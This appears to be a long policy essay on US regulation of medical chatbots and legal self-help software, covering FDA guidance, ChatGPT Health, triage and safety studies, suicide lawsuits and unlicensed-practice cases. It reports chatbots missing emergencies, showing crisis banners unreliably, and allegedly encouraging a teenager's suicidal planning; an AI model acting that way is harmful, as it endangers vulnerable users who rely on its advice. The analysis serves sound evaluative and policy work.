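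Whoop refused to switch the feature off, Bloomberg Law reported in August (*Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning*, 2025). The company had indirect support from the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had told a House committee in late June that he would like all Americans to use wearables, a category that includes Whoop's bands (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, *Blood Pressure Rising*, 2025). His enthusiasm for wearables did not stop the FDA's device staff from sending their letter less than three weeks later.

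In January 2026 the FDA changed its wellness guidance to allow blood pressure estimates for wellness purposes, and Whoop's chief executive called the update a "major development", MedTech Dive reported. The agency closed its case on Whoop's blood pressure feature in June. *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), the closeout letter, cites the new guidance and changes that Whoop had made to the feature and its labelling. Whoop had therefore made some concessions, although it kept the feature on sale throughout. The pressure on the FDA came from Whoop and, less directly, from a cabinet secretary. The FDA did not cite customers' wishes as a reason for closing the case, although Whoop's customers may well have liked the feature.

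### The two documents of 6 January 2026

The FDA published its new wellness guidance and its new decision-support guidance on the same day, without asking for public comment first. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise device companies, call the lack of a comment period unusual for changes of this size. It also means there is no file of submissions showing who asked for which change.

In a television interview, FDA commissioner Martin Makary said that industry wanted clear guidance and that markets and investors wanted predictability, according to Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy*. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that he also promised to "get out of the way" of tools that doctors find useful. Shares in the smartwatch maker Garmin rose nearly 3% on the news, and shares in three makers of glucose monitors rose between 1% and 4%.

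The FDA kept its view that software offering doctors a single recommendation is a device, but announced that it would not enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate. It did not explain how it would judge whether only one was appropriate, though it published paired examples that show where it still intends to enforce the rules.

| Software for a doctor | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Device rules still apply |
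|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Estimates the risk of future events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Infection | Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, hospital stays and past prescriptions | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Back pain | Assigns a patient with chronic pain to one course of care | Does the same for sudden pain after an injury |
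| Lung transplant | Estimates the risk of death at 90 days and one year | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements |

The device rules apply again when software is used in urgent situations or analyzes raw signals, because a doctor then has little chance to check its output. Gonzalez and Newberger wonder why the FDA chose enforcement discretion when it could have read the exclusion more broadly. The FDA's choice suspends enforcement of the rule on single recommendations without narrowing the rule itself.

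The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) is more permissive. Under it, a product that senses blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation without piercing the skin may count as a wellness product if its maker intends the readings solely for wellness. The maker must not claim "medical grade" accuracy or offer treatment guidance, and must validate any values that mimic clinical ones. The product may suggest that seeing a professional could help, but it may not call the reading abnormal or name a disease. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, who will be told to seek medical advice but not why.

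Neither the FDA's decision-support guidance nor its wellness policy exempted medical chatbots from device review. The FDA still treats software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, and one example in its decision-support guidance is a program that helps a person with diabetes calculate an insulin dose before a meal. The wellness policy does not cover a diagnostic chatbot, because it excludes products that refer to specific diseases or give guidance on treatment. The law firm Honigman, in *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, describes the changes as added flexibility in certain areas and not a wholesale revision, a description that is accurate for chatbots.

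Makary's spoken description of the guidance was looser than its text. He told Fox Business that companies could offer software "simply providing information" without FDA regulation, according to Athletech News. A chatbot company could easily apply that phrase to itself, but the interview does not change what the guidance covers. Makary also said in the interview that he did not want people changing their medicines based on an estimate.

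### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI opened a waiting list for ChatGPT Health within days of the guidance. Users could connect their health records, and OpenAI promoted the service as a way to understand test results and prepare for appointments. The company said the service was designed "to support, not replace, medical care" and was not for diagnosis or treatment. Anthropic followed with plans for its assistant, Claude, to summarise a user's medical history, explain test results and detect patterns across health measurements.

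Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* credits the new guidance for this burst of products. The timing is weak evidence for that, because a service that connects to medical records takes far longer than a few days to build. The text of the guidance also gave OpenAI no exemption it could rely on. A friendlier FDA may have made the launch feel safer, but no public evidence shows that OpenAI waited for it.

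Reason, a libertarian magazine, also asserts that consumers are demanding access to diagnostics, but it gives no measure of that demand. The usage figures and surveys that OpenAI and the pollsters had published are better evidence. Users' influence on this history is easiest to see in the launch of ChatGPT Health. So many of them had brought health questions to a general chatbot that a dedicated version made commercial sense.

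### Is ChatGPT Health already a device?

Martin and Peile argue in an article for the Petrie-Flom Center that the FDA can claim authority over ChatGPT Health. They cite OpenAI's knowledge of how people use ChatGPT and the lack of guardrails against self-diagnosis. They also point out that the FDA can claim authority over the whole product if one function is intended for diagnosis, even if another only encourages exercise.

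The point about functions is sound, but on intent Martin and Peile would do better to rely on what OpenAI advertises than on what it fails to prevent. The company invites people to connect their records and have their blood test results explained. If the explanation includes what the patient probably has, or which medicine to change, the advertised service comes very close to the recommendations to patients that the FDA calls a device function. OpenAI's best defence is that explaining a result is education, like a laboratory leaflet. That would hold for a general account of what potassium does in the body, but it gets harder to maintain as the answer draws on one patient's age, prescriptions and earlier results.

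Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, written after the November 2025 meeting, argues that mental health apps such as Ash and Wysa are wellness products rather than medical devices because their makers do not claim to diagnose or treat anything. The apps offer coping skills, mindfulness exercises and techniques that resemble cognitive behavioural therapy. The article contrasts them with Rejoyn and DaylightRx, which their makers market as treatments and the FDA regulates accordingly.

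For a modest app, that argument fits the FDA's own policy, which lets a maker claim that its product helps people manage stress, but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder. But the argument wrongly treats the maker's claims as the whole test of intended use. The article's own evidence also weakens the argument. To show that chatbots help people, it cites a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms among users of Therabot, a therapy chatbot that Dartmouth researchers built and tested in a randomised trial. Reducing the symptoms of depression is treatment, so a company that used that figure to advertise its own app would be giving the FDA evidence of intended use. The article also complains about the cost of regulation, including an annual registration fee of $11,423, but that affects whether regulation is worthwhile, not whether a product is a device.

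The article's reasoning depends on these apps not tailoring advice to a diagnosis, so it also doesn't apply to ChatGPT Health, which is designed to tailor its answers to the user's records.

The stronger legal case is that at least some of what ChatGPT Health does is a device function, but that case remains untested. The FDA could settle the matter by sending OpenAI a letter like the one it sent Whoop, but it has since abandoned the boldest part of that letter's reasoning, and its August 2026 discussion paper left open which generative functions count as devices. Enforcement would also be much harder than against Whoop, which could have disabled one feature on one band. If OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT Health, its users could still paste the same blood results into ordinary ChatGPT.

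### What has passed review

On 10 June 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, but the FDA had cleared UpDoc, the insulin app, in December 2025. The report probably missed it because little in the public record identified UpDoc as generative AI. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) shows that the FDA's databases list UpDoc as a "calculator, drug dose", under a regulation originally written for calculators of lung function. The FDA's public documents mention a "Conversation Service" but do not identify a language model. UpDoc announced a clearance on 25 June, after the congressional report, but Innolitics, a consultancy that helps firms through FDA review, was not certain whether this was the December clearance or a newer one.

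The label reflects how the developers divided the work between the language model and the fixed algorithm that sets the dose. The language model turns what the patient says into structured facts, such as a reading, a missed dose or a symptom, and passes them to the algorithm. Innolitics points out that the language model cannot invent a dose, but it might record the wrong blood glucose, and the algorithm would then calculate correctly from a false number.

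The FDA also approved a plan for future changes, which lets UpDoc update parts of the software without a new application as long as the dosing logic stays fixed. The agency did not ask for a clinical trial, but Stanford researchers tested the idea behind the app between 2021 and 2022 in a randomised trial of a voice-based assistant for adjusting insulin.

The firm sought this clearance through an ordinary application. Innolitics now advises other developers who want to avoid the slower De Novo route to copy the pattern and keep the model away from the final clinical decision. In March 2026 the FDA granted breakthrough designation to a patient-facing generative application from RecovryAI. The designation gives a maker closer contact with reviewers and priority in review, but not permission to sell.

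### State laws on AI therapy

Three states acted on therapy chatbots in 2025 without waiting for the FDA. Illinois went furthest with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 for each violation. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work. Nevada's Assembly Bill 406 bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental health care and from supplying one programmed to do so, with penalties of up to $15,000. Utah, which separately lets an AI system renew some prescriptions, regulated therapy chatbots instead of banning them. Its House Bill 452 requires suppliers of mental health chatbots to disclose that the user is talking to a machine, limits advertising within the conversation and restricts the sale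 of users' data.

These laws follow the logic of professional licensing and apply most clearly to products that present themselves as therapists. Illinois exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so a Chicago resident can still describe months of depression to a general chatbot and ask what to do. None of the three laws covers advice on physical illness.

The future of state chatbot laws is also uncertain. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order authorising the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers burdensome. Martin and Peile count more than 200 state chatbot statutes that could be affected.

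### The same product in Europe and Britain

OpenAI's disclaimer would probably carry more weight under EU law than under American law. European regulators consider a narrower range of evidence, so Martin and Peile's arguments about missing guardrails and known use would count for less. The argument from advertising would still apply, since an invitation to have test results explained is promotional material. If a regulator accepted that argument, OpenAI would probably need approval from a notified body. In Great Britain, a firm that openly claimed a medical purpose could face less review than in the United States, because it might be able to declare its own compliance.

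OpenAI excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom from ChatGPT Health's first release. Privacy law is at least as likely a reason as medical device law. People in those countries could still ask ordinary ChatGPT about their symptoms.

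## What happens to people who take medical advice from chatbots?

There is still no good estimate of how often a general chatbot's medical advice leaves people better or worse off. Firms don't have to run a trial unless they apply for clearance, so most of the evidence comes from university researchers, who test chatbots on written cases or ask volunteers to imagine an illness. In the best of these studies, the chatbots did well on their own, but people who used them did no better than people who didn't.

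### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues published that study, a randomised trial called *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program behind a chatbot.) They gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios to imagine themselves in. In one, a student of 20 gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Each person chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the plausible conditions.

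The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

When the researchers gave a model the whole scenario, it nearly always named a relevant condition, but people who talked to the same model usually didn't name one.

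| Who named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the whole scenario | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| The model, at some point in a conversation with a participant | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| The participant, in the final answer | under 35% | under 35% | under 35% |

The drop from the first row to the second came largely from how people described the case. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the opening message left out necessary information. Seven of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model.

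The drop from the second row to the third happened after the model had given the right answer. Models suggested about two conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of those suggestions were right. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 39% were right, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. When a chatbot lists a brain bleed next to migraine, the patient has to choose between them, whereas a doctor who suspected a bleed would send the patient to hospital.

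The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The control group named a relevant condition in a little under half of cases, compared with about a third for chatbot users (an odds ratio of 1.76). The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do. Only 43% of all answers were correct, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

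Bean and colleagues' online summary of the trial overstates its results when it concludes that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The conclusion holds for naming the illness, but the groups tied on choosing where to go for care, which probably matters more to a patient's health. The trial is good evidence that these chatbots did not help, but weaker evidence that they did harm. The participants were also reading from a script, whereas a person with a real headache can answer questions the script didn't cover and has a much stronger reason to keep asking.

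The models in the trial date from 2024, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether real users would benefit, and there isn't much evidence on that yet. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a trial from around the same time, compared a symptom-checking app with a language model. Lay people made better decisions about seeking care after using the app, but not after using the language model. A much larger trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 people to compare a chatbot with ordinary web search. It finished in July 2025, but its results do not appear to be out.

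### A therapy chatbot and a waiting list

The 2025 trial of Therabot, the Dartmouth therapy chatbot, is closer to real care than the Oxford study because its participants had real symptoms, which the researchers measured. The researchers recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave about half of them the chatbot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Among depressed participants who had the chatbot, symptoms fell by 51% on average. Reason's article against regulating such apps relied on this figure.

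People on the waiting list also improved, by about half as much. Many people join a trial when they feel especially bad and would have improved somewhat anyway, so the 51% overstates the chatbot's effect. The remaining difference was still large for a mental health treatment. But people on the waiting list knew they were missing out, and part of the difference may come from the attention the others received. This is one reason the FDA's advisers wanted therapy chatbot trials to use a tougher comparison.

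The researchers had also trained Therabot on expert-written dialogues, and they read its conversations during the trial. They stepped in 15 times over a participant's safety and 13 times to correct something the chatbot had written. Someone who describes the same symptoms to a general chatbot at home has no research staff reading the conversation, so the trial supports a supervised product for particular conditions but provides little evidence about ChatGPT.

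### How dangerous the advice is

Researchers have also graded the advice itself. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Haredasht and colleagues built a benchmark from 100 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, with details altered to protect the patients. Doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. A model made a severe error if it recommended an action that all three raters considered severely harmful, or left one out when all three considered the omission severely harmful.

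Wu and colleagues evaluated 20 language models and four specialised tools that search medical sources before answering. The systems' advice contained a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and the rest were harmful recommendations. In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and sending her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested going ahead slowly, with protective drugs.

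In an earlier version of the benchmark, GPT-5 made 14.5 severe errors per 100 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 13.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made 11.8, according to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*. In the current version, the specialised tools have the lowest rates of severe errors. AMBOSS advertises that its tool has the highest overall score, and Doximity advertises in *Which AI gives the safest medical advice* that its tool beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the four tools.

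The omission figure probably overstates the danger somewhat. The automatic grader often counted actions as missing when the model had implied but not stated them, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might reasonably have left to the doctor. The danger to patients may be greater, though, because the questions in the study came from doctors and included the relevant history. Patients also have no way of knowing that an answer has skipped a test, which a doctor might notice.

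*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to patients' own questions to be unsafe. This is closer to how the public uses chatbots, but an unsafe answer harms someone only if they act on it.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 101 generalist doctors, who wrote treatment plans with and without GPT-5.4. The doctors did better with it, but still scored below leading models alone. They often left out good recommendations the model had given them, and those who used it exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average. The Oxford volunteers had trouble with the same step, so a lack of medical training can't be the whole explanation.

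### Missed emergencies

Less than seven weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a team at Mount Sinai in New York published a test of its triage, or advice on how urgently someone needs care. The team wrote 60 cases for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race or sex and whether a relative played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose between home care, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department.

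In 52% of its answers on emergencies, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of getting emergency care. That figure comes from 64 answers about just two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 answers on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis. For minor problems, it recommended more care than the patient needed in 65% of its answers. This fits the conclusion of *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* that language models do not help people who are unsure whether they need a doctor at all.

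In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues objected that the Mount Sinai test was more like an exam than a conversation, because the chatbot had to answer with one letter and could not ask questions. They gave the same 60 cases to six leading general models (they could not get ChatGPT Health in Australia) and changed the format. On the four emergency cases, 17% of the models' answers fell short in the original exam format. When the cases were written as a patient might write them, 50% of answers fell short if the models replied in prose and 21% if they replied with a single letter.

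The 50% figure makes the advice look worse than it was, because graders had to assign each prose answer to one of the four levels. They scored the advice in every miss as "within 24 to 48 hours", but much of it told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if a blood glucose reading was high. Across the full set of cases, six in ten prose answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report. The doctor who audited the grading also disagreed that the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency department immediately.

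Requiring a model to answer with a single letter can also make it look much worse. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department for an asthma patient in 25 out of 25 answers when it could write freely, but in only 4 out of 25 when it had to pick a letter. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies when people use it at home.

The other main finding from Mount Sinai holds up better. ChatGPT Health can display a banner linking to a crisis line when someone describes suicidal thoughts, but the banner appeared in only 4 of 14 cases. It appeared more reliably for a patient with no method in mind than for those who had one. In one pair of cases, it appeared all 16 times when the patient described only symptoms, and never when the same message included normal blood results. The answer format was the same in both cases, so it can't explain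 the difference.

Newer models still miss emergencies, some more often than others. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a benchmark of questions about breathing problems, found that ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 8% of high-risk answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Each figure comes from only 50 answers. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underestimated the urgency of emergencies 23 times and rated their confidence as high every time, so their confidence ratings gave no warning of the errors.

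### Lawsuits and case reports

The most serious accusations against chatbot companies concern suicide. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI. They allege that over months of conversation ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over deaths.

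A transcript can prove that a chatbot gave a particular answer, and it can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to test for, but it can't show how common the failure is or whether the person would have lived without the chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. By then, about a tenth of the world was using ChatGPT each week. The World Health Organization counts roughly 720,000 suicides a year, so if users die by suicide at the average rate, about 70,000 of them would do so each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. The lawsuits can't show whether chatbots raise or lower that number, because any people ChatGPT may have talked out of suicide don't appear in court files.

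Case reports of physical harm have similar limits. In 2025, doctors in Washington state described a 60-year-old man who had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He arrived at hospital with bromide poisoning and developed paranoia and hallucinations. The doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT a similar question, it suggested bromide and noted that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning. That makes his story plausible, but it doesn't establish whether ChatGPT suggested bromide to him as a food ingredient or for some other use, such as cleaning.

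Stories of benefit are no better as evidence. Bean and colleagues mention a newspaper report that ChatGPT had found the cause of a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors failed. Like the bromide case, it shows only that such an outcome is possible.

Apart from written tests and individual cases, there is little evidence about what users do after getting advice. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 real sessions with a public symptom checker in 2025, but it relies on what users said they intended to do next. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review article, notes that an experiment on self-diagnosis with ChatGPT found many wrong answers but didn't measure actual misdiagnosis or delayed treatment.

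### Compared with what?

Whether a chatbot's error rate is acceptable depends on what its users would have done without it. They might have seen a doctor, searched the web or done nothing, and the evidence supports a different conclusion in each case.

In the trial by Wu and colleagues, the leading models scored higher than generalist doctors working on the same cases. But both the doctors and the models had a case that somebody had already written up. In a clinic, much of the skill lies in gathering that information, by asking the question the patient didn't know was important and listening to her chest. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing stage the "preformulation gap". The Oxford results suggest that the gap is large, at least for older models. A patient who uses a chatbot instead of visiting a doctor therefore loses more than the benchmark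 scores imply.

*Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (2025) found that language models correctly answered about 80% of 150 health questions, compared with 50% to 70% for search engines. But in the Oxford trial, the control group, most of whom used web search or their own knowledge, named more relevant conditions than chatbot users did. The results may differ because researchers in the first study typed in complete questions and graded the answers, while ordinary people in the Oxford trial had to decide what to type and what to believe. The Oxford trial is therefore the better guide to what happens at home, although it used older models. Comparing chatbots with web search is also getting harder because search engines now put AI summaries above their results.

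Chatbots look best when compared with no help. Wu and colleagues worked out what would happen if a doctor took no action on each of their 100 cases, and found a potential for severe harm in 37% of them, more than for any model. Therabot also did better than a waiting list. But Wu and colleagues used cases that a doctor had thought worth a specialist's time, and doing nothing in such cases is often dangerous. For a cold, doing nothing is usually the right treatment, so a chatbot that sends the patient to a clinic wastes the patient's time.

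People who want lighter rules tend to compare using a chatbot with getting no help, and people who want stricter ones tend to compare it with seeing a doctor. Most users still see a doctor, so for them the chatbot is mainly an alternative to a search engine. For those who skip a visit on its advice, the right comparison is with the doctor they didn't see, unless the visit was unnecessary. Getting no help is the right comparison only for the minority who can't afford or reach a doctor. A regulator that used that comparison for everyone would approve nearly all chatbots, including for patients who had a better option.

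### What a test before release would have caught

A review before release would probably have found some of these failures but not others, depending largely on whether the failure shows up in a short test on a fixed version of the product.

| Failure | Would a test have caught it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | Probably | Testers can write cases with an agreed level of urgency |
| Wrong doses | Probably | The right dose can be calculated in advance |
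| Unreliable crisis banner | Probably | It failed repeatedly in a few hundred test answers |
| Users leaving out symptoms | Only if real people took part | Simulated patients communicated better than real ones |
| Safeguards weakening in long conversations | Probably not | Most tests use a single message |
| Changes in the model | No | A test covers only the version tested |
| Uses outside the stated purpose | Mostly not | Testers concentrate on what the maker says the product is for |

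The first two rows depend on a well-designed test. A reviewer who relied only on single-letter answers might have rejected GPT-5.2 over its asthma advice, which was correct when the model answered in its own words.

Bean and colleagues tried a cheaper way to test chatbots, replacing each participant with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, nearly twice as often as real people, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

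Long conversations are harder to test. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want tests with the patient's replies scripted in advance, so that a chatbot can ask questions before it gives advice. That would fix the most artificial part of the Mount Sinai test, but a script of a few turns would still be far shorter than the months of conversation in the Raine case.

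The Raine case also shows why a maker's stated purpose is a poor basis for deciding what to test. Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, and Garcia's son was talking to a fictional character. Neither product claimed to treat depression, so a review of medical claims would not have covered either product.

A new version of a model can be much safer or much less safe than the last. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, an early study of 37 emergency patients, found that ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe triage advice in 41% of cases and ChatGPT 4.0 in 22%. A regulator that had tested only the older version would not have known about this improvement.

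Testing with real people can be quick and inexpensive. Bean and colleagues collected their data in under eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25, about £3,000 in all, so a company the size of OpenAI could easily run such a trial before each major release. Academic publishing is much slower. The Oxford results appeared sixteen months after the last participant finished, and by then OpenAI had released several newer models.

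## Has the rule against unlicensed legal advice held against self-help tools?

Lawyers' groups and state regulators in the United States have used the ban on the unauthorised practice of law against a book, a computer program and a website, but the public could still buy all three afterwards. Usually a court or a legislature narrowed the ban to allow the product. Chatbots reached the public without any such change. People without lawyers now use them to draft lawsuits, and in October 2026 a federal court in Chicago was still considering whether OpenAI is therefore practising law without a licence.

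### A book and a computer program

Norman Dacey, a Connecticut estate planner with no law licence, published *How to Avoid Probate!* in 1965. The book explained how to keep property out of probate, the court process for settling a dead person's affairs, and supplied forms for readers to fill in. It was the country's best-selling non-fiction book in 1966. The New York County Lawyers' Association took Dacey to court, and in 1967 a state appeals court upheld an order against selling the book in New York. New York's highest court reversed that decision in December, adopting the view of a dissenting judge who had pointed out that Dacey wrote for the general public and had no personal relationship with any reader. The ruling narrowed the rule against unlicensed legal advice so that it no longer covered a book that gave every reader the same advice.

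Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for home computers, asked users questions, suggested which of about a hundred documents they needed, and adapted the text to their answers. A committee that the Texas Supreme Court appoints to police unlicensed practice sued the publisher, Parsons Technology. In January 1999 a federal judge called the program a "cyber-lawyer" and banned its sale in Texas.

The Texas legislature happened to be in session, and by June it had exempted books, forms and software from the ban, provided the product states clearly that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. A federal appeals court then lifted the judge's order. Parsons never had to show that the program's wills were valid. The maker of a chatbot could plausibly claim the same exemption by displaying the same warning.

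### LegalZoom, DoNotPay and Upsolve

LegalZoom, founded in 2001, put a similar questionnaire on a website and had employees check the answers for completeness. Customers in Missouri brought a class action, and in 2011 a federal judge ruled that a jury could find the company had practised law. LegalZoom settled before trial and stayed in business, so Missouri's rule was bypassed without being repealed or declared inapplicable.

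North Carolina narrowed the rule. The State Bar had told LegalZoom to stop in 2008, and the two sides fought for years. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled, in a case about dentists, that members of a profession who sit on its licensing board can face antitrust claims unless the state actively supervises them. LegalZoom filed an antitrust suit against the bar within months, and the bar settled. In 2016 the legislature exempted document websites from the rule, on stricter terms than Texas had set. A licensed lawyer must review every template, customers must be able to see the document before they pay, and the company may not disclaim liability.

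DoNotPay, which began in 2015 as a tool for contesting parking tickets, later advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In January 2023 its founder, Joshua Browder, planned to have the program feed arguments to a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. He cancelled the plan, saying that state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution. The rule kept the program out of the courtroom, but it did not stop the company from selling legal documents to subscribers.

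The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, eventually acted against DoNotPay, alleging that the company had never tested whether its output matched a lawyer's and employed no lawyers to check it. The final order, in 2025, required the company to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. DoNotPay could still draft legal documents. The licensing rule was therefore bypassed, and a control that applies after release partly replaced it. The FTC's case depended on what DoNotPay had claimed, so the agency has much less basis for acting against a firm that offers a general chatbot and promises nothing about law.

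Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers to give free advice on filling in a standard court form to people in New York who were being sued over debts. Under New York law, that counts as practising law without a licence. In 2022 a federal judge stopped the state from prosecuting Upsolve and its volunteers, on free speech grounds. In *Upsolve v. James* (2025) the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, overturned that order. It accepted that legal advice is speech but held that the licensing rule applies whatever the adviser's message is, so the state has to meet only an intermediate standard of justification, not the strictest one. It sent the case back to the lower court to apply that standard.

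Upsolve is the clearest example of the rule holding, in that case against volunteers trained for the narrow task of advising debtors on a form. A chatbot will advise a debtor on the same form at any hour, although nobody has trained it for that form or supervises what it says.

### The rise in lawsuits without lawyers

The share of federal civil cases involving a self-represented litigant hardly changed for about twenty years, but it has risen by about half since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Three studies measure the rise. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) counts plaintiffs who sued without a lawyer and examines the wording of their complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) uses a larger set of cases and also tracks what happened in them. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito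 and Yang, 2026) looks for a comparison group that might separate the effect of AI from other changes.

| | Cohen-Sasson | Shah and Levy | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 2.8 million, fiscal years 2008–2025 | More than 4.5 million, fiscal years 2005–2026 | Yearly totals for 89 federal districts, 2010–2025 |
| Who counts as self-represented | The plaintiff | Either side | Either side |
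| Share before ChatGPT | 11.33% | About 11% | 11.6% in 2022 |
| Share after | 16.94% | 16.8% in 2025 | 16.8% in 2025 |
| Complaints tested for AI text | 12,842 | 1,600 | None |
| Share that looked AI-written | 13.9% of those not on a court form | 18% in early 2026 | Not measured |

These shares exclude prisoners' petitions and state court cases. State courts handle more than 90% of American civil cases, including nearly all evictions and debt claims, so the shares provide little information about the disputes in which people most often lack a lawyer.

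### What the text tests can detect

Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three habits of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also score highly because some people write that way. The 13.9% is the increase over that earlier level among free-form complaints. A looser threshold gives 15.4% and a stricter one 10.3%. Among complaints on the courts' standard forms, which leave less room for free writing, the increase was 4.3%.

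The score can show that complaints as a group have changed, but not that a chatbot wrote any particular one. It also misses people who asked a chatbot whether they had a case and then wrote the complaint in their own words.

Shah and Levy used a commercial detector called Pangram, which flagged only one of 800 complaints filed from 2019 to 2022. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that such detectors do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text and wrongly flag people whose first language isn't English. The single flag in 800 answers most of the first objection but less of the second, since the sample probably contained few self-represented writers. Volunteers, many of them lawyers and journalists, uploaded the documents, which included complaints by lawyers. Georgetown Law mistakenly describes all 1,600 as filings by people without lawyers. The 18% is therefore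 an estimate for a mixed group, not the share of self-represented litigants who use AI.

### Did chatbots cause the rise?

A before-and-after comparison can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time, because everyone got access to it at once. Shah and Levy make no causal claim, though they find the pattern hard to explain without AI. Georgetown Law offers two other explanations. One is that household debt has risen, and people in debt can't afford lawyers. The other is that in 2025 the Trump administration cut back the federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of consumers and victims of discrimination, which left more people to sue for themselves.

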